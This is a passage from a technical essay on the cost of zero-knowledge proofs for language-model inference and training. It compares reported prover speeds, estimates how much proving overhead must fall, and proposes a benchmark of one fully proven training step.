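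Better evidence comes from proofs of predictions, which have become much faster. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved a prediction by GPT-2, a small language model, in under 25 seconds, 185 to 279 times as fast as two earlier systems. Gailly and colleagues then reached 174 tokens a minute for the same model and report a further gain of 20 to 60 times over the state of the art. Smaller fields also help. Xia and colleagues ran one prover on the same transformer block with two kinds of commitment. Proving took about 14 seconds with elliptic-curve commitments and a 254-bit field, and 9.3 seconds with hash-based commitments and a field built from 31-bit numbers, but the hash-based proof was seven times as large.

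The company Attestable advertises the most striking figure, 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 31B on a single H100, but it is also the least reliable. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company has published no proving time, memory requirement or soundness analysis. An H100 can read the model's 62 gigabytes of 16-bit weights about 54 times a second, and ordinary text generation reads them once per token. The advertised speed may therefore be the speed of generating text, with the proof produced later.

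### Which gains carry over to training

The backward pass consists mostly of matrix products, so faster sumchecks and better GPU code should help it as much as they help the forward pass. Better lookup arguments should help too, with extra tables for the derivatives. The proof can be split by layer in both passes, since each layer's gradient depends only on the gradient from the layer above and on values the prover has already committed to.

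Other savings depend on the weights staying fixed, so that the prover can reuse one commitment. LoRA allows this for the frozen weights, but a lender training all the weights would need new commitments after every step. Liao and colleagues took 304 to 554 seconds to make the commitments for their 13-billion-parameter models. Those commitments probably cover the weights. If so, a lender training with AdamW, which stores two more numbers per weight, would need about 15 to 28 minutes per step for commitments alone. Larger batches spread this time over more tokens, because the number of weights stays the same.

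DeepProve's main idea also offers little to ordinary training. A language model writes one token at a time, and proving each step separately would repeat a great deal of work, so Gailly and colleagues check the finished text as a whole. Training on existing text already processes the whole text at once, so there is no repetition to remove. The idea would help with reinforcement learning, where the model trains on text it wrote itself.

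Low precision is harder to carry over to training. Xia and colleagues note that small language models give nearly the same output with 12-bit integers, but they leave open whether such formats are accurate enough for training. Small gradients round to zero when the fixed-point unit is too coarse, and a finer unit can make values overflow a 31-bit field. Some of zkGPT's savings may also shrink in training. It merges constraints in the network's nonlinear functions, but the backward pass needs the inputs to those functions again, so the prover may have to keep values that a proof of a prediction could skip.

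### How large a reduction is needed

If proving takes $k$ times as much computation as training, and the developer is willing to spend a share $s$ of its training budget on the proof, the overhead has to fall by a factor of

$$\frac{k}{s}$$

| Starting point | Overhead now | Reduction needed to match the cost of training | Reduction needed to fit within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues' estimate | 500,000 | 500,000 | 5 million |
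| zkDL, by a rough count | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| VeriLoRA, if the proof is complete | 1,400 | 1,400 | 14,000 |

For a $100 million training run, an overhead of 1,400 would mean a $140 billion proof.

Specialized chips could provide part of the reduction. Xia and colleagues list two designs whose developers report speeds 46 and 12 times that of a GPU. If the faster chip achieved its full speedup on proofs of training, and better proof methods added another factor of 60, an overhead of 1,400 times the cost of training would fall to about half that cost. An overhead of 500,000 would fall to about 180 times the cost. Both calculations are optimistic, because only three of the twenty accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed were tested on neural networks, all of them convolutional, and gains in separate components rarely multiply in full.

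Cutting the prover's work from half that of training to a tenth may be the hardest part. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, each layer's forward pass does roughly 3.3 billion multiplications per token and produces about 900,000 intermediate values, more than half of them attention scores. That is nearly 4,000 multiplications per value, which take about 20 picoseconds on a GPU doing 400 trillion operations a second. A prover limited to a tenth of that time would have 2 picoseconds per value. In that time, an H100's memory can deliver about 7 bytes, less than two 4-byte numbers.

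The prover has to read each value more often than that, because it must commit to the value before it learns the verifier's random numbers, then read it again for the lookups, sumchecks and openings. If the prover used as many resources as training did, it could read each value about 16 times, which could conceivably be enough. Proving a full run with 10% of the training resources would probably require a method that avoids committing to most of the intermediate values, or hardware that handles them much more efficiently than a GPU does.

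For a small run, the cost of a proof should be judged in dollars rather than as a share of the training budget. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 2.9-day proof of the lender's 1,000 LoRA steps would cost about $140. That could be hundreds of times the cost of the fine-tuning, but it would be a negligible expense for a lender facing a regulator. Even the four-month proof would cost less than $6,000, and the lender could divide the work among many GPUs to finish sooner.

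### A measurement that would settle the dispute

Both sides are extrapolating from small networks, incomplete steps or predictions. Researchers still need to measure a proof of one complete training step for a language model with at least a billion weights. The step should update every weight with AdamW, and the proof should include normalization, softmax, new commitments to the weights and optimizer state, and the work of joining it to the previous step. They should also time the ordinary step, without a proof, on the same GPUs, at its normal precision and with a batch large enough to keep the GPUs busy.

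They should then repeat the test with wider layers and larger batches. In theory, sumcheck's advantage grows with the size of the matrices, so the overhead should fall. Xia and colleagues found that VeriLoRA's overhead instead rose from 5,000 at 64 tokens to 11,100 at 2,048, but short texts leave a GPU partly idle, which slows ordinary training and so lowers the measured overhead. If the overhead were below 100 and kept falling as the model grew, the hardware gains already reported could make a full-run proof practical. If it stayed level above 10,000, large developers would have to rely on sampled proofs, replay or trusted hardware for the foreseeable future.
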